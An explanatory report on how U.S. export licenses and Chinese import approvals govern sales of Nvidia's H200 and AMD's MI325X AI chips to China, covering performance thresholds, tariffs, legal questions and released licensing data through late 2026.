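# U.S. and Chinese Licensing of AI Chips and the Distribution of Computing Power

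## What are the two licensing regimes, and why does one AI chip need both?

The United States and China both control the sale of advanced American artificial intelligence (AI) chips to Chinese companies. Since October 2022, the U.S. government has required an export license for the most capable of these chips. An export license is permission to send a controlled item to a particular buyer abroad. China's government decides which companies may bring these chips into the mainland, mostly through unpublished instructions. A chip needs both governments' permission to lawfully reach a data center in mainland China.

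Most of the dispute in 2026 has concerned one chip, the H200, which the Californian company Nvidia designs for data centers. It belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation. U.S. controls still bar Chinese buyers from purchasing chips from the newer Blackwell generation.

### One order, from Taiwan to the mainland border

Suppose ByteDance, the Chinese internet company that owns TikTok, orders 10,000 H200 chips. That number is realistic, because the Financial Times reported in August that ByteDance and its rival Tencent had each received that many (cited in Moon, 2026, *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips*).

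Nvidia designs the chip, but the contract chipmaker TSMC manufactures it in Taiwan, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). In practice, the chip cannot lawfully go directly from Taiwan to mainland China. U.S. law covers it even before it enters the United States, because foreign direct product rules extend American controls to goods that a foreign factory makes with certain American technology or software. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that issues export licenses, wrote such a rule for advanced computing chips in its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022).

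Since January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has reviewed applications to export Nvidia's H200 chips to China case by case, with no presumption either way, but only if the chips ship from the United States. For shipments from anywhere else, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) keeps a presumption of denial, which means officials refuse an application unless they see a strong reason to grant it. The chips therefore go from Taiwan to the United States first. Nvidia owes a 25% tariff when they arrive, and an independent American laboratory tests a sample to confirm their specifications. Only then can the chips leave under a license for a specific Chinese customer.

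The chips often go next to Hong Kong, where Nvidia warehouses many of its products. U.S. export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the chips need their U.S. license before they can be shipped there. They need Beijing's import approval to enter the mainland. A chip in Hong Kong can therefore have a U.S. license and still be waiting for Chinese approval. About 600,000 H200s were in that position in early November 2026, according to two unnamed people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story.

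ByteDance now needs Chinese import approval. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversee purchases of AI chips in China. In *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, James (2026) put the U.S. limit at 100,000 chips per company, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. If that figure is right, the 10,000 chips ByteDance received were about a tenth of its U.S. limit.

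Nvidia's reported sales don't fit the Hong Kong estimate well. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. Spread over 600,000 chips, that comes to $4,000 each, far too little for an H200. Either Nvidia booked much of that stock in other quarters or had not yet counted it as sold, or the estimate is too high. On November 17, Nvidia told investors that it was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China, without explaining why.

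### What the chip does

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers called weights. To produce an answer, a computer multiplies the user's input by those weights and adds up the results, billions of times. Most of these multiplications don't depend on one another, so AI chips, also called accelerators, do thousands of them at once and finish far sooner than a processor that does them in sequence. "Compute" means the usable computing power that these chips supply, which depends on the number and quality of the chips and on the data centers that run them.

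Developers use compute to train models and to run the finished models for users, which is called inference. In training, the computer works through an enormous body of text or other examples and adjusts the model's weights a little at a time. A large training run uses thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results, so the speed of the links between chips matters as well as the speed of each chip. Inference splits more easily into separate jobs and often depends most on memory.

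The H200's main advantage is its high-bandwidth memory, which consists of chips stacked in layers and mounted in the same package as the processor, so that data travels a short distance over a wide connection. The H200 has 141 gigabytes of this memory, with a transfer rate of 4.8 terabytes per second. A language model writes its answer in small pieces, roughly a word at a time, and the chip has to read through the model's weights again for each piece. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each occupies 140 gigabytes, nearly the whole memory, and reading it once takes about 0.03 seconds. A chip serving a single user could therefore write no more than about 34 pieces a second, however fast its arithmetic.

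Operators get around this limit by serving many users each time the chip reads the weights, which also takes memory. Nvidia reports that the H200 runs inference on Llama 2, a model of this size, 1.9 times as fast as its predecessor, the H100. The two chips do arithmetic at the same speed, but in Nvidia's comparison the H200 handled 32 requests at once and the H100 only eight.

### Total processing performance

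U.S. regulators needed a number that would tell a controlled chip from an uncontrolled one. Since October 2023 the main one has been total processing performance (TPP), which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which is the basic step of the arithmetic described above. Manufacturers count this as two operations on their data sheets, so the formula includes a 2. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number that the chip multiplies. Chips process shorter numbers faster but less precisely, so the formula multiplies by the bit length to keep the choice of format alone from making a chip look faster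 or slower. If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds their scores. If different bit lengths give different totals, the highest total counts.

For the H200, the calculation has one trap. Nvidia lists the chip's 16-bit speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second, but that figure assumes "sparse" data, in which the chip can skip half the multiplications because the values are zero. BIS counts only dense data, with nothing skipped. Halving the figure gives about 989.5 trillion operations per second, which already includes the factor of 2:

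989.5 × 16 = 15,832

The 8-bit figure gives the same result, since half of 3,958 is 1,979 and 1,979 × 8 is 15,832. (A lower-power version, the H200 NVL, scores about 13,400.) The 2023 rule controls any data center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and the H200's is more than three times that. The rule also controls some slower chips with enough performance per square millimeter of silicon, a ratio BIS calls performance density.

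TPP does not account for memory, so the H100 and the H200 have the same score even though the H200 is much better for inference. This omission began to matter in 2025.

### Two gates, and a separate control on materials

"Dual licensing" is a convenient but slightly misleading name for these controls. Washington licenses exports of chips, and Beijing controls imports of the same chips. Beijing also licenses exports of materials that chipmaking depends on, such as gallium and certain rare earths. Those mineral controls are China's closest counterpart in form to the American chip controls, but they don't apply to a finished H200 entering mainland China. ByteDance's order is subject only to the U.S. export controls and the Chinese import controls.

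An American export license rests on a statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and on regulations published in the Federal Register. The seller applies for the license, and the technical thresholds and review policy are public, though most individual decisions are not. China's import approval, which the buyer seeks, has no comparable public text. Outsiders learn its terms when officials tell companies and someone at a company tells a reporter. Readers can therefore check claims about U.S. requirements against the text, but claims about Chinese requirements usually rest on unnamed sources and on how trade proceeds afterwards.

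A U.S. license allows Nvidia to ship chips and a Chinese approval allows ByteDance to receive them, but neither obliges the company to do so. If either government refuses, the other's permission is of little use for sales to the mainland. In its quarterly filing of May 2026, Nvidia told investors that it could not then offer a competitive data center product for China that both governments would approve. It had held small H200 licenses since February but had earned nothing from them. The $2.4 billion came later, after Beijing began letting some chips in.

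### From the first controls to the H200 decision

The U.S. government first restricted Nvidia's best chips of the time, the A100 and the H100, in August 2022. The October 2022 rule extended this to a general control on advanced chips for China, with a presumption of denial for most applications. The rule covered a chip only if it exceeded both a threshold for processing performance and a threshold for the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and the H800, which stayed under the link-speed threshold. Slower links hinder large training runs, but the chips remained very capable.

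BIS closed that route a year later. Its October 2023 rule dropped link speed as a test and made processing performance enough by itself to trigger the controls, according to the National Law Review. The rule also added a test for performance density. BIS, quoted in Export Compliance Daily, said it made the changes because chips below the 2022 limits had still been useful for training advanced AI with military applications. The A800 and H800 now needed licenses, as did exports of controlled chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going.

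Nvidia then built the H20, which had much less processing power but kept fast memory, making it weak for training but good for inference. Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter that ended on April 27, 2025. On April 9, U.S. officials told the company that the H20 needed a license too, and on April 14 they added that the requirement would last indefinitely. According to Nvidia's securities filing, the requirement covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two, and the officials cited the risk that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. TPP measures neither memory bandwidth nor link speed. Fortune (2025) reported that the controls also covered a rival chip, AMD's MI308. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use.

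Washington changed course within months. From August 2025 it licensed some H20 sales to some Chinese customers, and officials said they expected the government to receive 15% or more of the revenue, though they never put that in a regulation. But China resisted the sales. In July its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, had summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in the H20, or hidden ways to access or control the chip. Nvidia denied there were any. According to Nvidia, the Chinese government also discouraged customers from buying the company's data center chips and pointed them to Chinese suppliers. In September, China's antitrust authority issued a preliminary finding that Nvidia had discriminated against Chinese customers by selling them degraded products, which U.S. export controls had required it to do.

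H20 sales did not recover. Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, part of its annual report of February 2026, reports about $60 million in H20 revenue under the August licenses, little more than 1% of what the chip had earned in a single quarter before the ban. Beijing's discouragement probably explains much of the shortfall, but the licenses were also limited, so the figure does not isolate Beijing's effect.

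On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China if the U.S. government received 25% of the revenue. That share later became the 25% tariff. Blackwell and its successor, Rubin, stayed banned. The decision broke with the pattern of the previous three years because the H200 was the same chip Nvidia sold to American customers, not a version cut down for the Chinese market. According to Wu, ByteDance and Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, quickly asked Nvidia about buying it. Wu also relayed a report that Chinese regulators had called in both companies and Tencent to ask how many they would need.

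### What each government wants

In 2022, BIS justified the controls by citing military and police uses of advanced computing in China, naming nuclear weapons design, hypersonic missiles, autonomous military systems, intelligence and mass surveillance. In its 2023 rule, BIS put more emphasis on AI itself, arguing that models trained on advanced chips could improve such weapons and surveillance tools. By January 2026, BIS had shifted to writing about maintaining American technological superiority and setting conditions to keep China's advanced computing from exceeding that of the United States. An administration can pursue that aim while letting China buy many chips, as long as they are not the best ones and American buyers come first.

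Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, and David Sacks, then an adviser to Trump, supported the H200 decision. The two argued, according to Wang and Delach's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, that sales would bring in money and keep Chinese developers dependent on American software, specifically CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips. Code written for CUDA is hard to move to another maker's hardware.

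Beijing's aims must be inferred from official remarks and from state newspapers such as *People's Daily* and *Economic Daily*, which are weaker evidence than a published rule. The writers whom Wang and Delach surveyed do not deny that China is short of high-end compute, but they worry that Washington could cut off the H200 as abruptly as it cut off the H20. They also want Chinese chipmakers to have the customers and practical experience that Nvidia would otherwise take, and they distrust foreign hardware in sensitive systems. They object to CUDA because it ties Chinese developers to Nvidia, which is why Sacks and Huang liked it. The more a sale would increase that dependence, the stronger the case becomes both for Washington to license it and for Beijing to block it.

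The Chinese companies that would use the chips have been keener on them than their government has. Wu's sources expected large orders if officials approved the purchases, because the H200 outperformed Chinese chips at training large models, and most Chinese chips were better suited to inference.

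## What must a seller do to get a U.S. license for China?

A company that wants to sell H200s in China must apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Under the bureau's rule of January 15, 2026, the application faces a presumption of denial unless the chip stays within two performance ceilings and the seller makes the required certifications. Officials review applications that meet these conditions case by case and can still refuse them. BIS expected the rule to bring about 100 more applications a year, because companies are more willing to apply when they don't expect an automatic refusal.

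### The ceilings

The chip must have a TPP below 21,000. BIS now also measures memory and requires a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 gigabytes per second. DRAM is a computer's working memory and includes high-bandwidth memory. The total adds up the bandwidth of the connections between the processor and its memory chips, whether those chips are inside the same package or beside it.

| | TPP | Share of ceiling | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Share of ceiling |
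|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 75% | 4,800 | 74% |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 99.6% | 6,000 | 92% |
| Ceiling | 21,000 | | 6,500 | |

BIS's other example is the MI325X, made by Nvidia's American rival AMD. AMD lists its 8-bit speed as 2,614.9 trillion operations per second without sparsity. Multiplying that by 8 gives 20,919, which is 81 below the limit. BIS does not explain its choice of numbers, but it probably picked them to allow the MI325X and little beyond it. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, fails both tests, with a score of about 36,000 and a memory bandwidth of 8,000 gigabytes per second.

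The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. This excludes chips designed only for export, according to *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), a note by the law firm Morgan Lewis. Nvidia has built chips to fit American limits before, but a new export-only chip with half the B200's performance would not qualify, even though it would pass both limits. The seller must also explain any change to the chip's specifications since launch.

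### What the seller certifies

The seller needs a buyer before it applies. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748*, a copy of the application rules as they stood in August 2026, requires applications for AI chips to include a purchase order or similar contract. The order can be conditional on BIS granting the license, and BIS will generally license no more chips than the order covers.

The seller must also certify that the exports will not delay any existing or new U.S. order for any of its advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times, and will not use factory capacity that would otherwise produce similar or better chips for American users. The second promise is hard to verify because nobody can observe what the factory would have made instead. TSMC makes Hopper and Blackwell chips with closely related processes, so a production line making H200s could probably make newer chips.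 The promise is easiest to keep for chips already in stock.

The seller must also certify that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence use, or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. It must certify that the transaction involves no company on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organizations that need a license for many American goods. Both certifications also cover anyone who would use the chips over a network. The buyer must describe how it screens its own customers and physically protects the chips, and the seller passes this description to BIS.

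BIS also wants a list of intended remote users who are based, or whose parent companies are based, in China, Russia, Iran or five other places. For a Chinese cloud provider such as Alibaba, that could include most of its customers. If the buyer rents out computing power, the seller must verify that the buyer won't transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to users not disclosed in the license application, unless BIS authorizes it. Alibaba has posted the weights of many earlier Qwen models for anyone to download. Read literally, the rule would stop it from doing the same with a Qwen model trained on licensed H200s. The rule does not mention open models, and BIS may not have intended this.

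Before each shipment, an independent laboratory must confirm the chips' specifications. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the tests there and own no stake in any of the companies involved. It can test a sample of its own choosing from each batch. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) promised tests of "performance and security." But the rule only requires the laboratory to check the seller's description of the chip's capabilities, such as its processing performance, memory and link speed. It does not require a search for tampering or hidden functions.

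A seller can apply before meeting all these requirements if it commits to making every certification before export. BIS may therefore approve a license for chips that no laboratory has yet tested.

### The 50% cap

The seller also has to show that China and Macau will receive no more than half as much of the product as American customers have received. BIS measures this by adding up the TPP of all the chips shipped to customers for use in the United States between the product's launch and the date of the application. Chips of the same model have the same TPP, so the rule in effect limits the number of chips.

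Suppose Nvidia has shipped 1,000,000 H200s to American customers when it applies. Their combined TPP is about 15.8 billion, and Nvidia can export up to half that to China, or 500,000 H200s. If it has already exported 300,000 there, it can export 200,000 more. If American customers then buy another 100,000, Nvidia can add 50,000 to its next application. China can therefore receive at most a third of the H200s shipped to the two countries.

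Under this formula, a chip's allowance grows with its U.S. sales, so a chip designed for China gets none. The allowance stops growing once American buyers move on to newer models. The cap applies to each product separately, so the allowances of qualifying chips add up, and the rule does not directly limit how much computing power China can buy in total.

### Why chips from Taiwan enter the United States first

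BIS keeps a presumption of denial for shipments from outside the United States, transfers within China, and exports to Chinese companies' sites abroad. A buyer in China therefore can't easily resell its chips to another Chinese company, and Nvidia has a better chance of getting a license to supply Tencent in Shenzhen than in Singapore.

BIS doesn't say why the chips must be exported from the United States. One practical reason is that the laboratory tests must take place there, but a tariff is probably the more important reason. On January 14, 2026, the White House announced a 25% duty on imported chips in the same performance class under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which allows the president to restrict imports that threaten national security. The duty and the BIS rule took effect on the same day, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review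 Policy for Exports* (2026). Together, they mean that Nvidia owes the duty on a foreign-made chip before it can export the chip under a license, as ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* explains.

The U.S. government needs both the export rule and the tariff to collect the money. Without the export rule, Nvidia could ship H200s directly from Taiwan to Hong Kong and owe no American duty. If only the export rule existed, Nvidia would face delays and pay for freight and testing to route the chips through the United States, but would still owe no duty. The White House exempted chips imported for American data centers, so the tariff applies mostly to chips that will be re-exported.

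### Can the government charge for an export license?

In 2025, U.S. officials expected the government to receive at least 15% of H20 revenue, but they never put this in a regulation. The 25% tariff replaced that arrangement. Nvidia's licensed H20 sales were roughly $60 million, so a 15% share would have been about $9 million.

The tariff also comes due earlier than a share of revenue, which the seller owes only after a sale. An importer owes the tariff when the chip enters the United States, even if the Chinese customer never receives the chip. If the H200s waiting in Hong Kong in November took the lawful route, Nvidia had already paid the duty on them. The tariff may also be smaller than a 25% share of sales, because customs officials apply it to the chip's declared import value. If Nvidia declared $12,000 for a chip and sold it for $24,000, the duty would be $3,000, or 12.5% of the sale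 price.

The Constitution and federal statute both stand in the way of charging for an export license. The Constitution provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids fees for submitting, processing or considering a license application. The Supreme Court has applied the constitutional ban strictly. In *United States v. IBM* (1996), it struck down a tax on insurance for exports in transit. In *United States v. United States Shoe* (1998), it rejected a harbor charge on exports because the amount depended on the value of the cargo instead of the services the exporter used. A 15% share of H20 revenue has the same flaw because it depends on the value of the chips sold.

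Nvidia's agreement to pay is a weak defense of the payments if paying was the only way to get a license, because the government generally can't require a company to give up a constitutional protection in return for a benefit. A lawsuit was unlikely, though, because the companies best placed to sue, Nvidia and AMD, wanted the licenses. A better defense is that the constitutional ban on export taxes may not cover an H20 shipped directly from Taiwan to China, since the chip isn't exported from a U.S. state. That defense doesn't address the separate ban on license fees, which has no such geographical limit.

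The tariff has a stronger legal basis. Congress can tax imports, and in 1976 the Supreme Court upheld fees that the president had imposed on imported oil under section 232. The duty is also not formally a charge for a license, since the importer owes it whatever BIS decides. A critic could argue that it is in effect an export tax, because the White House exempted American data centers and BIS made entry into the United States a condition of favorable review. Routing the chips through the United States also weakens the government's geographical defense, because an H200 that has passed through an American laboratory leaves from a state.

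The refund rules strengthen this objection. U.S. customs law normally refunds nearly all the duty on imported goods that are later exported. The tariff can raise money from chips bound for China only if the government withholds that refund, as it has for most recent section 232 tariffs. An H200 that stays just long enough for testing also seems unlikely to threaten national security as an import. Still, courts often defer to presidents on such questions, and to strike down the charge, a judge would have to consider its effect rather than just its legal form.

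### What BIS approved

Section 1761(h) of the Export Control Reform Act keeps licensing data secret, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) shares it with the leaders of congressional committees on request, according to its *Information to Accompany House Foreign Affairs Committee document* (2023). A committee can publish the data if it decides that secrecy would harm the national interest. On November 19, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee published the data on Nvidia's and AMD's China licenses.

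Companies had asked to sell 3,444,160 chips and BIS had approved 879,868, according to a BIS summary dated May 11, 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026) reported that the approvals covered 21 applications. Nvidia accounted for almost 580,000 of the approved chips, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Political Wire's *Officials Approved Sale of 580,000 Nvidia Chips to China* (2026). That leaves about 300,000 for AMD.

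The breakdown by buyer comes from EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026):

| Buyer | Nvidia chips | AMD chips |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance (internet) | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent (internet) | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba (e-commerce and cloud) | 75,000 | |
| Kuaishou (video) | | 75,000 |
| DiDi (ride-hailing) | | 75,000 |
| Baidu (search) | 43,000 | |
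| BYD (cars) | 4,000 | |
| Other buyers | about 308,000 | |
| Total | about 580,000 | about 300,000 |

The figures for ByteDance and Tencent include subsidiaries, and the figure for other buyers is the total minus the named buyers' figures. AMD accounted for about a third of the approved chips but about 41% of their total processing performance, because its MI325X is faster than the H200.

Seven of the allotments in the table are exactly 75,000 chips. Nvidia applied in December 2025 to export 445,000 H200s to Tencent, and BIS approved 75,000 Nvidia chips for that company. The 75,000 figure looks like a standard maximum for each buyer-supplier pair, although BIS has not published one. Such a maximum is hard to reconcile with the limit of 100,000 chips per company that James reported, unless BIS changed the limit after May.

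It is unclear whether AMD has shipped enough MI325Xs in the United States to export all 300,000 approved chips. Under the 50% cap, it would need to have shipped 600,000 to American customers. Nvidia would need to have shipped nearly 1.2 million H200s to American customers to export its own total. The rule requires sellers to report their U.S. shipments to BIS, which does not publish them.

The license record does not show how many chips reached China. BIS marked the licenses "Approved, not shipped." On February 24, a Commerce Department official told the committee that Nvidia had not sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia still hasn’t sold a single H200 to China* adds that the department had not approved any such sales by then. If so, BIS granted all the H200 licenses in the record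 within eleven weeks. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, testified that shipments had begun but there had been "very few," according to J News Network.

### Did BIS review the buyers properly?

Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are all on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. Chris McGuire, a former U.S. official, called it "astonishing" that such companies had received more than 30% of the chips, and questioned whether the Commerce Department had done any serious national security review. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports both his criticism and the replies to it. The four companies account for 272,000 of the approved chips, or 31%, so his figure is accurate for approvals, but it doesn't measure deliveries.

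Two facts weaken the criticism. The Pentagon's list mainly stops the Defense Department from doing business with listed companies and does not by itself prohibit exports to them. The Pentagon also added some of the buyers only after BIS had approved their licenses, Bloomberg Law reported. But Tencent had been on the list since January 2025, and it accounts for 150,000 chips, or 17% of the total. The January rule requires the seller to confirm that the chips are not for a military end user. BIS may have had good reasons to accept that confirmation for Tencent, which the Pentagon had already linked to China's military, but the public has not seen them.

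The committee also pointed out that every application rated the risk of the chips being diverted to someone else as "low." That description suggests that the sellers supplied the ratings, in which case the uniformity is unsurprising and reveals little about BIS's own assessment. It would matter more if BIS accepted the ratings without checking them. Several Nvidia applications named Maginfra and New Matrix, which the committee's Republican chairman, Brian Mast, described as suspected smuggling fronts. The New York Times had reported that the two firms had empty offices and ties to companies under U.S. sanctions. Mast said it would be a tremendous concern "if" BIS had approved sales involving them, but he did not claim to know that it had.

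BIS replied that Congress had received information on denials as well as approvals and that several agencies take part in licensing decisions. The second point has some support, since a 1995 executive order lets the State, Defense and Energy departments review license applications. Tanna and Mishra's *Nvidia H200 Chip Sales to China Held Up by US State Department* also reported that the State Department delayed H200 sales. Nvidia said that review and licensing had taken more than half a year, with strict conditions and limited volumes. That period must extend beyond the approvals in the released record, because the Tencent application came less than five months before the May summary.

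Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment research firm Bernstein, thought the approvals were "not that many" and noted that BIS had granted only about one in four of the chips requested. This is good evidence that BIS limited quantities but poor evidence that it examined buyers carefully, because a flat maximum of 75,000 would produce a low approval rate even if officials never investigated any customers. Companies could also ask for far more chips than they expected to get, because a purchase order that depends on approval commits the buyer to little. The rate is also hard to compare with earlier years. Shepardson reported that the government approved 69.9% of export license applications involving China in fiscal 2022, but that figure counts applications for all kinds of goods, whatever their size.

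Reporting on Nvidia's lobbying has added to the doubts. Tim Teter, the company's general counsel, spoke several times a day with officials including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to unnamed sources in CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026). These conversations don't prove that officials skipped any step of the review. Senators can ask Lutnick about them under oath on December 17, the date given in EconoTimes' *Lutnick Testimony Broadens Scrutiny of Nvidia’s China-Related Chip Risks* (2026).

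## What does Beijing require before a foreign AI chip can enter?

A Chinese company importing H200s into the mainland needs the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the government's main planning agency, to approve each order. The company has to say how many chips it wants and why Chinese chips wouldn't meet its needs. Officials may approve fewer than requested, restrict how the company uses them, and tell it to keep most of its American-licensed chips outside the mainland.

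No published rule contains these requirements, and most accounts of them rely on unnamed sources. Many of the accounts come from The Information, a technology news site that first reported the December 2025 meetings, the January 2026 order freeze and the July plan. Other outlets repeated its stories, so several articles about one decision may rely on the same few sources.

### From demand surveys to a customs block

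Chinese officials had already used this kind of control on weaker Nvidia chips. In September 2025, the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, told companies including Alibaba to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D and cancel their orders, according to unnamed people cited in Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). Nvidia had designed the workstation chip to stay within the American limits, and several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands. The Financial Times initially reported that the order covered all of Nvidia's AI chips but later dropped the word "all," according to a correction in Bloomberg's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025). Reporters had no text of the order they could use to check its scope.

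On December 10, 2025, two days after Trump said he would allow H200 sales, the NDRC and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to forecast how many of the chips they would need. Officials promised guidance once they had reviewed the answers, according to Tom's Hardware's *China holds 'emergency meetings' to discuss Nvidia H200 purchases*, which relays The Information's account. Two unnamed people told the Financial Times that buyers would probably have to apply for permission and explain why Chinese suppliers could not meet their needs. They added that officials had not made a final decision, according to Trivium China's *China thinks twice about allowing imports of advanced Nvidia chips* (2025). The July plan later included the same test of whether Chinese suppliers could meet buyers' needs.

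Without waiting for guidance, the companies had ordered more than two million H200s by the end of December, at about $27,000 each, or about $54 billion in total. Nvidia had only 700,000 in stock. *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say*, a Reuters story published in The Standard, attributes those figures to unnamed sources. In the first full week of January, officials asked some companies to halt their orders, apparently to keep them from stockpiling chips before the government settled its import conditions, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026).

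On January 13, the day the Trump administration formally approved H200 exports, Chinese officials summoned technology companies and told them not to buy the chip unless necessary. The same week, customs authorities told customs agents that H200s could not enter China. The Standard cites three people briefed on the instruction, and one source said the wording was so severe that it was "basically a ban for now." Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had therefore been wrong to say a few days earlier that purchase orders implied Beijing's approval, a remark reported in *China reportedly tells tech firms to pause Nvidia H200 orders* (Nusca, 2026).

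Officials gave no reasons and did not define "necessary." Reuters could not establish whether the instruction covered existing orders. *China keeps market door half shut for Nvidia despite US export approvals* (Gülen, 2026) reports that The Information's two sources described the directive as "deliberately vague" and gave university research as an example of a purchase that might qualify.

### Approvals, a smaller plan and the first deliveries

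Beijing reversed itself about two weeks later, while Huang was visiting China. It cleared ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy more than 400,000 H200s in total, and other companies joined a queue for later batches, according to Reuters' *China approves first batch of Nvidia H200 chip imports, sources say*. Three unnamed people confirmed the approval, and two of them gave the number. Reuters could not find out what criteria officials had used.

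No deliveries followed for months, partly because of delays on the American side. Nvidia said in late February that Washington had approved only small amounts of H200s for customers in China. The buyers had also not yet placed orders under the Chinese approvals, according to Wang and Delach. Larger American licenses later allowed the three companies to buy 225,000 Nvidia chips, little more than half the number Beijing had reportedly cleared.

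By May the main obstacle was in Beijing. The Next Web's *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that China's central government had not let companies buy the chips because it wanted them to invest in domestic industry. Lutnick had a motive to blame China, but Colette Kress, then Nvidia's chief financial officer, also said in May that the company did not know whether China would admit any H200s, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026).

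On July 8, The Information reported that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI developer DeepSeek that they could buy a limited number of H200s, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reported that the South China Morning Post had its own source for the plan, which makes the evidence better than usual. According to *Beijing rations Nvidia H200 chips to its top AI firms* (Trivium China, 2026), companies could use the chips only for training and only with public data, not customer information.

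Trivium China also relayed that the planned total was less than half of what the companies had requested early in the year. If the total was close to 200,000, they had requested more than 400,000, about the number Beijing had supposedly approved in January. The two groups of companies are not identical, so the match may be a coincidence. But the January clearance may also have been provisional, or Reuters' sources may have mistaken a request for a decision.

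Six days after the July story, BIS's Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that, in his assessment, there had been very few shipments to mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). This is one of the firmest facts in the chronology because Kessler spoke on the record. It also implies that nearly all of the Hong Kong stockpile arrived after mid-July.

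The first sizable deliveries came in August, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 chips, together about a tenth of the July ceiling. Other companies expected similar amounts, according to TechRepublic's *ByteDance, Tencent Receive 20,000 Nvidia H200 Shipments Under Relaxed Beijing Rules* (2026), citing the Financial Times. In early November, one unnamed person told Reuters that several major internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 chips, and other sources said Beijing had still not approved large-volume imports, AsiaOne reported.

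Nvidia's accounts are at least consistent with that. At $27,000 each, the $2.4 billion of Hopper products it sold to China in the quarter to October 25 would be about 89,000 H200s, enough for eight companies to receive 10,000 each. But the accounts don't show where the chips were, and some may have stayed in Hong Kong.

Kress, by then interim chief executive, did not say whether the shipping halt she announced on November 17 was permanent, according to Reuters. A Chinese refusal could explain the halt, but so could a decision by the U.S. government or Nvidia. No newer Chinese import decision had become public by early December.

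### Which agency does what

The NDRC approves major investment projects and helps set industrial policy, so it already had a say in where companies build data centers. It reviews orders for H200 servers one at a time, the Financial Times reported in August. MIIT regulates the electronics industry and promotes domestic chipmaking. It led the December surveys with the NDRC, and Tom's Hardware reports that the two have overseen AI chip purchases since the first American controls in 2022. How they divide the work, and which prevails when they disagree, is not publicly known.

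Customs can stop chips at the border. An instruction to customs agents affects every importer at once, whatever the NDRC thinks of a particular order. Officials can halt shipments in a day and later resume them for selected companies, as they seem to have done between January and August.

The Cyberspace Administration handles security. It is the only agency in this group that has publicly cited published law. When it summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged backdoors in the H20, it demanded an explanation under China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, according to Wang and Delach. Its order to cancel the RTX Pro 6000D two months later became known only through unnamed sources. Reports about the H200 seldom mention the agency, though the July restriction to public data addresses the same security concerns.

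### Buying Chinese chips alongside

Officials have repeatedly considered linking imports to purchases of domestic chips. A December 2025 proposal would have capped a company's Nvidia purchases relative to its existing and planned purchases of Chinese accelerators. RTÉ's *China asks some tech firms to halt Nvidia orders* reported in January that The Information expected the government to require some domestic purchases. When Beijing cleared the first batch later that month, Reuters reported that a quota was still under discussion. All of these accounts rest on unnamed sources. None gives a ratio, and there is no good evidence that officials ever adopted one.

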